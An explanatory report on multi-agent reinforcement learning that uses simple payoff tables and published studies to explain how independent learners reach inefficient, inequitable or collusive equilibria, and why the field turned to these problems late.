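# Equity, Collusion and Harmful Equilibria in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

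## Several learners in one environment, and three ways the result can be bad

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) studies how several agents in a shared environment each learn to act from rewards. An agent is any program that makes decisions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated traders as examples. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward for itself, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the group does well. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) points out that agents which all maximise their individual rewards may not reach an efficient collective outcome. The result can be bad in three ways: all the agents can end up with less than they could have had, a few can take most of the gains, or the agents can prosper together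 by making people outside the system worse off.

### Learning alone

With a single agent, reinforcement learning is a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. What the agent tries to maximise is its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over time:

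G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. Albrecht and colleagues stress that γ is part of the problem and not a setting to tune for faster learning, because changing γ can change which policy is optimal. In their example of a Mars rover returning to base, the long route is best at γ = 0.95 and the short, dangerous one at γ = 0.5.

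The agent usually starts without knowing how the environment works, so it has to try things. Q-learning, one of the most popular methods, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

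In this formula, r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value. The term in brackets is the gap between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the agent closes. Suppose all entries are 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, and an action gives a reward of 5. Its entry rises to 0.5. If the agent stays in the same state and the action gives 5 again, the new estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 5.45, and the entry rises to 0.995. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but with some small probability it picks at random so that it keeps learning about the others.

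For one agent in an environment with fixed rules, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at the right pace (the rates must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number). In practice, people often keep the rate constant, because rates that meet this condition can make learning very slow.

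### Learning together

The standard model with several agents is the Markov game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. Unlike in the single-agent loop, the next state depends on the actions of all the agents, and each agent gets its own reward. An agent's return therefore depends on every agent's policy. If all the rewards are identical, the agents are a team, and if they always sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Most situations in which the agents have separate owners fall between these extremes and are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

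A small mixed-motive game is enough to illustrate everything that follows. It has two agents, A and B, one state, and two actions, "hold back" and "grab". Each cell of the payoff table gives A's reward, then B's.

| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when all act selfishly than when all cooperate.

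Suppose A and B are fishers on the same lake. Holding back means leaving enough fish for the stock to recover, grabbing means taking everything the nets will carry, and 3/3 is the outcome we hope for. Suppose instead that they sell the same product. Holding back now means keeping the price high, grabbing means undercutting the other seller to take the customers, and 3/3 is the outcome we fear, because buyers pay the high price. The numbers are the same in both cases. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) is one of several works to note that two research communities have formed around these two readings. It describes economists as treating cooperation between sellers as a harm to consumers, and reinforcement learning researchers as treating the same behaviour as a goal.

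The simplest way to train A and B is independent learning, in which each runs Q-learning on its own experience and treats the other as part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that this is sound if B's policy is fixed, because A then faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose best policy is A's best reply to B. But B is also learning, so its policy changes during training.

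Suppose the agents play the game repeatedly, with γ = 0.9 and no memory of earlier rounds. If B always holds back, grabbing earns A 5 in every round, a return of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and holding back once before grabbing ever after earns 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48. If B always grabs, the correct values for the same two choices are 10 and 9. Early on, B still holds back often, and A's estimates climb towards 50. But B is also learning that grabbing earns more, and as B changes, the correct values for A fall towards 10. A's learning changes the correct values for B in the same way. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* how any agent's improvement changes what the other agents experience.

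This problem, called non-stationarity, removes the convergence guarantee, which assumed fixed rules. Garrido-Merchán adds that an agent's stored experience comes from a combination of policies that no longer exists, and that its estimates become averages over the other agents' past behaviour, which need not be the value of any fixed game. Zhang and colleagues note that independent learners may fail to converge in general but often perform acceptably in practice.

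In the fishing game, the values of grabbing and holding back change with the other agent's behavior, but grabbing is always worth more. In other games, such as the stag hunt, which action is better also depends on what the other agent does. Two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 3 each if both settle for hares. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 1, while the other still gets 3. Hunting stag is therefore better if the partner hunts stag (4 against 3) but worse if the partner hunts hares (1 against 3). Which action a learner comes to prefer depends on what its partner happened to be doing while it learned, so two pairs of identical learners can reach different outcomes. Researchers call the question of which outcome they reach equilibrium selection.

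### What an equilibrium promises

If learning does settle, a natural place for it to settle is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Write Vᵢ for agent i's expected return, πᵢ for its policy and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the others. The policies marked with a star form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i, every starting state and every alternative policy πᵢ,

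Vᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*)

In a single round of the game, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by grabbing. If B grabs, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by grabbing. A therefore does better by grabbing whatever B does, and the same is true for B because the payoffs are symmetric. The only equilibrium is for both to grab and get 1 each. Both would get 3 if they held back, but that isn't an equilibrium because either agent could gain 2 by switching to grabbing.

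An equilibrium can be a bad result. The definition requires only that no agent can raise its return by changing its strategy alone, even if the agents could all do better by changing their strategies together. Garrido-Merchán observes that a designer who asks for equilibrium in this game has chosen a total reward of 2 over a total of 6, perhaps without realising it.

Suppose the agents play repeatedly, remember past rounds, and each follow the rule "hold back until the other grabs, then grab forever". An agent that keeps to the rule earns 3 per round, a return of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that breaks it earns 5 once and then 1 per round, a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more. So 3/3 is also an equilibrium for agents that weight future rewards heavily enough, which is good in the lake example and bad in the shop example. The calculation shows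 that this equilibrium exists, but gives no reason to think that two learners starting from nothing will find it.

Repetition also adds equilibria other than 3/3. A classical result, the folk theorem, implies that if the agents are patient enough, almost any feasible pair of average rewards above 1 each can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The rewards can be very unequal even though the rules are symmetric. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of 4.3 for one agent and 1.01 for the other. Roughly, A grabs in two rounds out of three while B always holds back, and B accepts this because the alternative is 1 per round forever.

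### How much, for whom, and at whose expense

Pareto domination is the weakest standard for comparing outcomes without favouring either agent. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. The outcome 3/3 dominates 1/1, so both fishers would prefer mutual restraint to the single-round equilibrium. But no outcome in the table dominates 5/0, because any change that helps B lowers A's payoff, so 5/0 meets this standard even though one agent gets everything.

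Going further requires a welfare function, a formula that turns all the learners' returns into one score. Two simple examples are the sum of the returns and the smallest return.

| Outcome | Sum | Smallest | Does another outcome dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 6 | 3 | No |
| 5/0 or 0/5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 1/1 | 2 | 1 | Yes, 3/3 |

Both scores rank 3/3 highest, but the sum ranks 5/0 well above 1/1, while the smallest return ranks 1/1 above 5/0. A system can therefore increase its total return while splitting it less evenly, or the reverse. Adding returns also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to both agents, which may not be true when the agents work for different people. Equity, or fairness, is how evenly returns are spread among the agents, or among the people they act for. Researchers measure it with several formulas, which can also rank outcomes differently.

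Neither score includes the buyers, who matter most in the two-seller example but have no row or column in the payoff table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers gain 8 when both sellers charge the low price and 3 when both charge the high one. Moving from the low price to the high one raises each seller's payoff from 1 to 3 and the sellers' total from 2 to 6, but it lowers the total for sellers and buyers together from 10 to 9. The outcome that is best for the agents by every measure above is therefore worse overall.

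Collusion differs from cooperation in that agents meant to compete profit jointly at the expense of a third party. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, compare collusion with the Nash equilibrium of the single round: the agents earn more and the third party's welfare is lower. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) distinguishes the two by application, with spontaneous cooperation harmful in pricing but highly desirable in navigation, network routing and resource sharing. However, the application does not always determine whether agents are cooperating or colluding. Fishers who land less fish so that the stock recovers are cooperating, while fishers who land less only to push up the price are a cartel, though the reward table might look the same in both cases.

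Researchers disagree about how much collusion should require beyond harm. The formal definition that Sivachandran and Paleja use also requires the agents to sustain the outcome by punishing any agent that departs from it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) considers only the harm that agents' actions do, regardless of whether the agents are strategic or even have coherent goals. Two pricing programs that drift to a high price and stay there without any threat of retaliation would be colluding under the harm-based definition but not under the stricter one. Buyers pay the same high price whether or not a threat sustains it, but the remedy may differ because removing threats helps only if they exist.

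A harmful equilibrium is a stable outcome of learning that is worse than an attainable alternative, either for the agents themselves or for people affected by them. "Stable" here means that the agents' policies have stopped changing as they learn, though the outcome may not be a Nash equilibrium.

The 1/1 outcome on the lake is bad because the total is too small. It is the plainest form of harmful equilibrium, since every agent would prefer 3/3 but none can get there alone. An outcome like 5/0, or the lasting arrangement at 4.3 and 1.01, is inequitable because the total is split so unevenly. Collusion is bad because it imposes a cost on someone outside the game. When collusion is stable, it is also a harmful equilibrium, though only for the buyers.

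## Why research turned to these problems late

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that until recently most research on multi-agent learning studied either pure cooperation, where agents share every interest, or pure competition, where they share none. Each of these settings rules out most, though not all, of the problems this report covers.

### Games with nothing to share

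In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, so V₁ + V₂ = 0 whatever policies they follow. No outcome is better for both players than another, so they can't get stuck at an outcome like 1/1 that both would give up for a better one. They can't collude either, because although their play might harm a bystander, they could never both profit from it. The results are unequal, since somebody loses, but Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that every combination of policies in such a game is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality can't separate good outcomes from bad ones.

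This depends on having only two players. In three-player poker, wins and losses still sum to zero, but two players can gain 1 each by colluding against the third, who loses 2. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that adding a third player typically gives at least one pair a chance to cooperate, even if only against the remaining player.

Two-player zero-sum games are also unusually tractable. Let u(a, b) be the first player's payoff when it plays a and its opponent plays b, and let xₐ be the probability with which it plays a. Its safest strategy solves a linear program:

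maximise v, subject to Σₐ xₐ u(a, b) ≥ v for every b

The xₐ must be non-negative and add up to 1. A computer can solve this in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The solution is the player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, and it guarantees an average of at least v against any opponent. If there are several equilibria, they all give v, and each player can take its strategy from a different one without loss. This isn't true in the stag hunt, where a hunter who plays the stag equilibrium against a partner who plays the hare equilibrium gets 1 when it could have had 3 or 4.

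The payoff table for chess is too large to write out, but the guarantee still gives a designer a definite target against any opponent. Success is also easy to see, because one side wins. Dafoe and colleagues list backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft among the most renowned achievements of multi-agent research, and suggest that such games may have received so much attention because they are tractable. The theory gets much harder when a game has several equilibria of different quality. According to *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, researchers have proved convergence to some Nash equilibrium in various settings, but usually need simulations or approximations to find out which one the learners reach.

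A single shared reward removes a different set of problems. Every agent gets the same return, so there is nothing to divide and no agent can gain at a teammate's expense. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents collecting resources across a field. If the agents share a reward, the best plan is to split the field and finish quickly. An agent rewarded individually may do better by first taking the resources nearest to the other agent, even if the whole job then takes longer.

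But a team can still end up in a bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents each get 10 when both choose X, 2 when both choose Y, and 0 when they differ. Y/Y is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone lowers both rewards from 2 to 0. Hammond and colleagues show a related failure with language models. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on a convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

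A shared reward can also conceal inequality among the people the agents serve. Traffic lights trained to minimise total waiting time might keep drivers on one side street waiting all day, and every light would still receive the same reward. Shared rewards exclude only inequity between the agents themselves and the incentive to exploit one another.

It is hard to say how research effort was divided between these kinds of game. Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then looked at which kinds each field cited. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Machine learning clearly favoured these games more than the other fields did, but they were still far from a majority of its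 multi-agent citations, and keywords are only a rough guide to a paper's subject. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes most work on MARL as fully cooperative. Most papers were probably about teams, although zero-sum games were probably the most famous.

### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known team benchmark is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019. Each agent controls one soldier, sees only its surroundings and fights alongside its teammates against a squad run by a fixed script. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022 and found that only one other environment rivalled SMAC in popularity. Because their sample included only cooperative papers, it can't show how much of the whole field was cooperative.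 Gorsane and colleagues tracked progress on the SMAC maps by win rate, which doesn't measure how individual agents fare, such as whether a squad always sacrifices the same soldier.

By 2021 the best algorithms won all or nearly all of their battles on most of the popular SMAC maps. Researchers responded mainly by making the battles harder. *How much can change in a year?* (2023) reports that the easy maps were being used less. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) uses a newer version of SMAC with randomised starting positions, but still compares its method with nine others by average win rate. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SMAC as a standard testbed and uses the allied team's expected return as the objective.

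Researchers had chosen team games first, and a win rate is a sensible score for a team game, so it would be too strong to say that the benchmarks caused the neglect. But benchmarks make an early choice harder to change, since the easiest way to show that a new algorithm is better is to run it on the maps everyone else used.

Algorithms are also harder to rank on mixed-motive games. Even when each team has a single score, the ranking can depend on the choice of maps. Gorsane and colleagues found that the algorithm QMIX outperformed another, VDN, on the 14 maps of the original SMAC study, but the difference disappeared on a plausible selection of six of those maps. They say the statistical tools they recommend suit shared rewards because there is only one return to track. In a mixed-motive game, researchers have to decide how to weigh several returns before they can compare algorithms.

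### Little demand, and two separate literatures

Hammond and colleagues give two practical reasons why these problems received little attention. Systems of interacting AI agents were rare, and those in use often ran in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Research on single agents also still had many unsolved problems, and adding more agents makes things harder.

This is reasonable for robots and advanced AI agents, but less so for pricing. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an estimate that by 2015 a third of Amazon's largest outside sellers were using pricing algorithms. Many of those programs may have followed fixed rules instead of learning, but many automated sellers were interacting with one another.

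The division between economists and reinforcement-learning researchers is a better explanation. The two groups worked "almost independently", according to the same paper. A machine-learning researcher whose agents stopped undercutting each other could report a success, and had no particular reason to ask whether customers were paying more as a result. Baumann describes a second division, between research on social dilemmas, which traditionally concerned people, and machine-learning research, which concentrated on computation.

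The prisoner's dilemma itself was already well known. *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality* (2019) counts 2,422 articles on it between 1951 and 2018, with a steady rise since the 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs made it popular. The articles come from many disciplines, and most have nothing to do with learning algorithms.

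Apart from the citation analysis and the survey of benchmarks, all of this evidence comes from researchers describing their own field, and the explanations are hard to test against each other. Researchers probably chose the early games mostly because they were tractable. Tractability can't explain why they neglected collusion, because the experiments that eventually drew attention to it used ordinary Q-learning, a method from the 1980s.

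### The exceptions before 2017

"Until recently" also needs qualifying, because some work on these problems dates from the 1990s. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued for studying cooperation between agents with mixed motives as well as agents with a common goal. According to Dafoe and colleagues, Kraus organised the subject by how far the agents' interests coincide, how many agents there are, whether they are people or machines, whether they can build institutions, and how many resources they need to communicate and compute. In 1998 Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed that Q-learners with a shared reward can settle on an equilibrium that is worse for the whole team than another available one.

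Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak came closest to the later work on collusion. In 2008 they simulated firms that used Q-learning in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The firms generally learned to produce less than they would in competition, which kept the price up, though they usually stopped short of full collusion. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Waltman and Kaymak published in an economics journal, which is consistent with the division between the two literatures.

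None of this changed the field's direction at the time. Dafoe and colleagues mention a 2005 review of machine learning in multi-agent cooperation, by Liviu Panait and Sean Luke, which still dealt mostly with agents that had a common interest. Researchers had found several of the problems early but did not begin sustained work on them until later.

### What changed

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind tested deep reinforcement learners in social dilemmas that unfold over many steps, including a game of gathering fruit. Earlier tests had usually used a payoff table with two actions. In the new tests, an agent had to learn from images how to move and compete for food, and whether it was cooperative or selfish depended on its whole policy. Baumann lists other work from the same period, including agents that learned the video game Pong under competitive, cooperative and mixed rewards, and an algorithm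 for cooperating with people in repeated games.

Two publications in 2020 broadened interest in these problems. Economists led by Emilio Calvano showed that Q-learning sellers could learn to charge prices above the competitive level. Dafoe and colleagues proposed a field called Cooperative AI, defined as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They grouped the abilities needed under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A self-driving car, for instance, has to understand what another driver intends and warn of debris on the road. A second driver might let it change lanes only if it can commit to moving on, and a whole city of drivers might need an institution such as congestion pricing.

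Part of their case was that games of pure conflict are rare. If two players have two actions each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a count of possible games doesn't show how often each one occurs in life. Their argument about timing was more persuasive. Learning methods had become good enough to attempt these problems, and researchers had already made tremendous progress on two-player zero-sum games. Cooperation also depends on conventions and institutions that are hard to change later, so AI systems deployed without attention to cooperation might lock in a poor equilibrium.

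Dafoe and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning was already moving away from zero-sum games, but much of that movement was towards team games such as Hanabi, a card game, and Overcooked, a cooking game. Zero-sum games offer no joint gain, and team games give every player the same reward, so neither raises the question of how to divide a joint gain. Their agenda listed collusion as a potential downside of cooperative ability.

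Hammond and colleagues gave collusion a more central place in 2025. They classify failures by the agents' objectives and by whether we want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' objectives | What we want | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | The agents fall short of the best result for all of them |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Cooperation | The agents reach an outcome that another one Pareto-dominates |
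| Collusion | Usually different but overlapping | Competition | The agents cooperate at someone else's expense |

The 1/1 outcome between the two fishers is a conflict in this sense, even if nobody fights, and the two sellers' high price is collusion. The 5/0 outcome isn't any of these kinds of failure, because nothing Pareto-dominates it. Hammond and colleagues discuss unfairness and inequality separately, among the ethical implications of multi-agent systems.

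Some researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' goals work against the result we want. If so, the field has spent much of its effort on miscoordination, the problem most likely to shrink on its own.

The rarity of groups of advanced agents is also a much weaker excuse for neglecting these problems than it was. Such groups were still relatively rare when Hammond and colleagues wrote, though some already traded assets worth millions of dollars. By late 2026, developers were routinely running language-model agents in teams, some of them very large.

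Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, find that mixed-motive benchmarks have still had less systematic coverage than cooperative and competitive ones. They had a reason to stress this gap because they were launching their own mixed-motive benchmark of 20 environments, but the continued use of SMAC supports their claim. Some mixed-motive benchmarks already existed, and they identify Melting Pot, a collection of dozens of small worlds that combine cooperation, competition and social norms, as the closest to theirs in spirit.

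Work on equity is even more recent. Engineers have long studied fairness in allocating resources, for example in setting data rates on telecommunications networks. But *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) describes fairness in MARL as "merely emerging as an active research area" and usually treated alongside cooperation. It adds that work on cooperation still most often aims to maximize the sum of everyone's returns.

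## How independent learners settle on harmful equilibria

Independent learners can reach a bad outcome in two ways. In a social dilemma, learning pushes every agent towards the selfish action from any starting point. In a coordination game like the stag hunt, the best outcome is an equilibrium, but agents that start by acting at random often learn to avoid it.

### Why every step leads to grabbing

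In the fishing game, let q be the probability that B holds back. Holding back earns A an average of 3q, and grabbing earns 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1. Grabbing is better by q + 1, which is at least 1 however B behaves.

Policy-gradient methods, the other main family of algorithms besides Q-learning, adjust an agent's action probabilities directly. They estimate how the average reward changes with p, then take a small step in the direction that raises it. A's average reward is

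J = 3pq + (1 − p)(4q + 1)

and its slope with respect to p is −(q + 1). The slope is negative for every q, so every step lowers p. B's steps lower q for the same reason, and learning stops only when both agents always grab.

Each step lowers the other agent's payoff by more than it raises the learner's own. If A lowers p by a small amount δ, A gains (q + 1)δ and B loses (4 − q)δ. At q = 1/2 that is a gain of 1.5δ against a loss of 3.5δ, but A's slope doesn't include B's loss. Two agents that hold back half the time earn 2.25 each. If both lower the probability to 0.4, they earn 2.04 each, and when they finish learning they earn 1, so they would have done better without learning.

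### What memory changes

Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if the agents play repeatedly and remember the last round. But memory helps only once an agent's partner has learned to use it. An untrained partner acts at random whatever happened in the last round, so the agent's choice affects only the current reward, and the gradient still favours grabbing.

Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, trained policy-gradient agents that saw the previous round's outcome on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with slightly altered payoffs (4 each for mutual cooperation). An agent trained against tit-for-tat, a fixed program that copies the other player's last move, learned to cooperate. In self-play, where an agent trained against itself, it quickly settled on always defecting, although better equilibria existed. The agent trained against tit-for-tat cooperated after every outcome, so a selfish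 partner could have exploited it.

They also warn about games with a known number of rounds. In the last round, neither agent has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. That makes the second-to-last round effectively the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A learner can follow this logic only if it can tell which round it is in, so ending games at random times avoids the problem.

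Learners with memory don't always settle on defection. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners cooperated often when they had a low learning rate, which preserves old experience, and a high discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards. They cooperated less when both were low, and defected completely at other settings. The temptation to defect was mild, since defecting gained an agent 0.2 per round, while mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 more than mutual defection.

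*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple version in which agents remember only whether both cooperated in the last round, which leaves four possible rules. Both agents always defecting can be an equilibrium, and so can both using a short-memory "grim trigger", which cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects otherwise. With the fishing payoffs and almost no random exploration, the paper's formula shows that both are equilibria whenever γ is above 1/2, which matches the earlier calculation. If the agents act at random in 10% of rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.56.

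If the agents start with random rules and switch straight to their best reply whenever they revise, three quarters of pairs end up always defecting and one quarter end up with grim trigger. Defection is more common because it is the best reply to three of the four rules, while grim trigger is the best reply only to itself.

Learning in the repeated game therefore has to select between equilibria, and if the agents are sellers, the cooperative one is collusion.

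### Running out of apples

The fishing game reduces the depletion of a lake to one choice. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave agents a resource that could run out during play. The agents moved around a map collecting apples. The probability that an eaten apple would grow back at each step depended on how many apples remained close by: 0.1 for more than four, 0.01 for one or two, and 0 for none. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, though firing it earned no direct reward.

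Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A single agent on its own map learned to harvest sustainably, so the method was capable of learning restraint. Groups went through three phases:

| Training episodes | What the agents did | Apples collected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 900 | Wandered, then slowly learned to find apples | Close to the highest level they ever reached |
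| About 900 to 1,500 | Harvested as fast as possible and emptied the map about halfway through an episode | Fell to less than half the level of random play |
| After about 1,500 | Learned to remove each other with the beam | Recovered to slightly above the starting level |

The decline occurred because each agent became better at finding apples, and together they left too few to regrow. The recovery came from the beam rather than a return to restraint. Agents removed by the beam couldn't harvest, so fewer were eating at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

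Perolat and colleagues compared agents late in training and found that those that used the beam earned more reward than those that didn't, no matter how many others used it. The equilibrium was therefore for everyone to use the beam, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had refrained.

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues reproduced this pattern with DQN in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), though the agents needed many training steps to reach stable behaviour. The researchers then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The PPO agents also learned to over-harvest but never recovered, even with longer training and different settings.

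Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the data each algorithm learns from. PPO learns only from its current behaviour, so once the agents are emptying the map, they mostly see what happens on an empty map. DQN also stores older experience and keeps learning from it. This explanation is plausible, but the algorithms differ in other ways, including how they explore, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. PPO was also the baseline for a remedy they were proposing. Still, the same game and rewards produced a temporary collapse with one algorithm and a lasting one with the other, so a collapse in simulation is evidence about the learning rule as well as the game.

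### Simulated climate negotiations

AI4GCC is a competition to design negotiation protocols for a simulated world economy. Each agent runs a region and divides its output among investment, cutting emissions and consumption. Agents are directly rewarded only for consumption, but judges score entries on a climate index and an economic index based on output. Jiralerspong and Gidel compared agents without a negotiation protocol before and after 10,000 episodes of training.

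| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' reward | 104.6 | 165.0 |
| Capital | 33,662 | 13,441 |
| Economic index | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Temperature rise | 4.51 | 4.55 |

Training raised the agents' reward by 58% but worsened the economic index and hardly changed warming. The agents learned to consume instead of investing because consumption earned reward, but the economic index did not count it. This mismatch, rather than a tragedy of the commons, explains most of the result. When Jiralerspong and Gidel forced the agents to put almost everything into investment and emission cuts, both indices improved greatly, but reward fell to 15.2.

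The result shows mainly that the judges and the agents were scoring different things. Jiralerspong and Gidel are more generally concerned about free-riding. A good protocol might create a cooperative equilibrium that simple self-play fails to find, and the competition would then reject the protocol because of a weakness in the learners.

### Why random starters hunt hares

In the stag hunt, neither hunter can gain by abandoning a partner who hunts stag. In a slightly harsher version than before, two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0 instead of 1, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag yields an average of 4q, which is more than 3 only when q is above 3/4.

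If a partner acts at random, the probability q that it hunts stag is 1/2, so hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3. For a policy-gradient learner, the slope of expected payoff with respect to its own probability of hunting stag is 4q − 3, which is −1 at the start. Both hunters therefore shift towards hare, which lowers q for each of them and reduces the expected payoff from stag further. They end up earning 3 each, although they would earn 4 each if both hunted stag, and neither would then gain by switching to hare.

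Unlike in the fishing game, the direction of learning depends on where the agents start. If the hunters take small gradient steps of equal size, they learn to hunt the stag only if their starting probabilities of hunting it add up to more than 3/2. If both probabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, this happens one time in eight. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If catching the stag takes five hunters, each of a hunter's four partners must join with a probability above 0.93 for the hunt to be worthwhile.

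*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) traces the failures of several leading algorithms, including QMIX, to this kind of feedback. Policies are almost uniform early in training, often because the algorithm encourages randomness so that agents explore. Each agent therefore first learns which actions work well with a partner that acts almost at random.

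Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because it gives every agent a higher payoff. They call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that its action is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action half the time. An equivalent test is to compare the squares of what an agent would lose at each equilibrium by switching actions alone. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger square. The loss is 4 − 3 = 1 at the stag equilibrium and 3 − 0 = 3 at the hare equilibrium, so the squares are 1 and 9.

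Continued exploration makes learners more likely to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán analyses a rule in which one agent at a time revises its action, usually choosing the better reply but sometimes making a mistake. In the milder stag hunt, where a lone stag hunter gets 1, a pair with a moderate error rate spends 85% of its time hunting hares together and 12% hunting stag together. As mistakes become rarer, the time spent hunting hares together rises to 99.995%. More data or a larger network wouldn't change this, because the learners are already responding correctly to each other's mistakes.

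Learners don't always settle on a bad equilibrium when one exists. In the team game where X/X earns 10, Y/Y earns 2 and a mismatch earns 0, X is the better choice whenever the partner picks it with a probability above 1/6. Learners that start by choosing at random are well above that threshold. They can settle on a bad equilibrium when an agent is penalized for attempting the best joint action alone and has a safer action available.

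### When the average hides the best action

Teams with a shared reward can fail in a similar way, called relative overgeneralisation. An agent estimates the value of each action by averaging its results across its teammates' actions, so an action that works acceptably with most of them can score higher than one that works excellently with the right one.

Suppose two robots can lift a heavy crate together (X) or move small boxes by either of two equally good methods (Y and Z). A robot that tries to lift the crate alone drops it. The table gives their shared reward.

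| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Y** | −10 | 4 | 4 |
| **Z** | −10 | 4 | 4 |

Against a random partner, X averages (10 − 10 − 10)/3 = −3.3, while Y and Z average (−10 + 4 + 4)/3 = −0.7, so both robots learn to avoid the crate. Z is a redundant safe option with the same payoffs as Y, but removing it changes which equilibrium the robots find. X then averages 0 and Y averages −3, so they learn to lift the crate.

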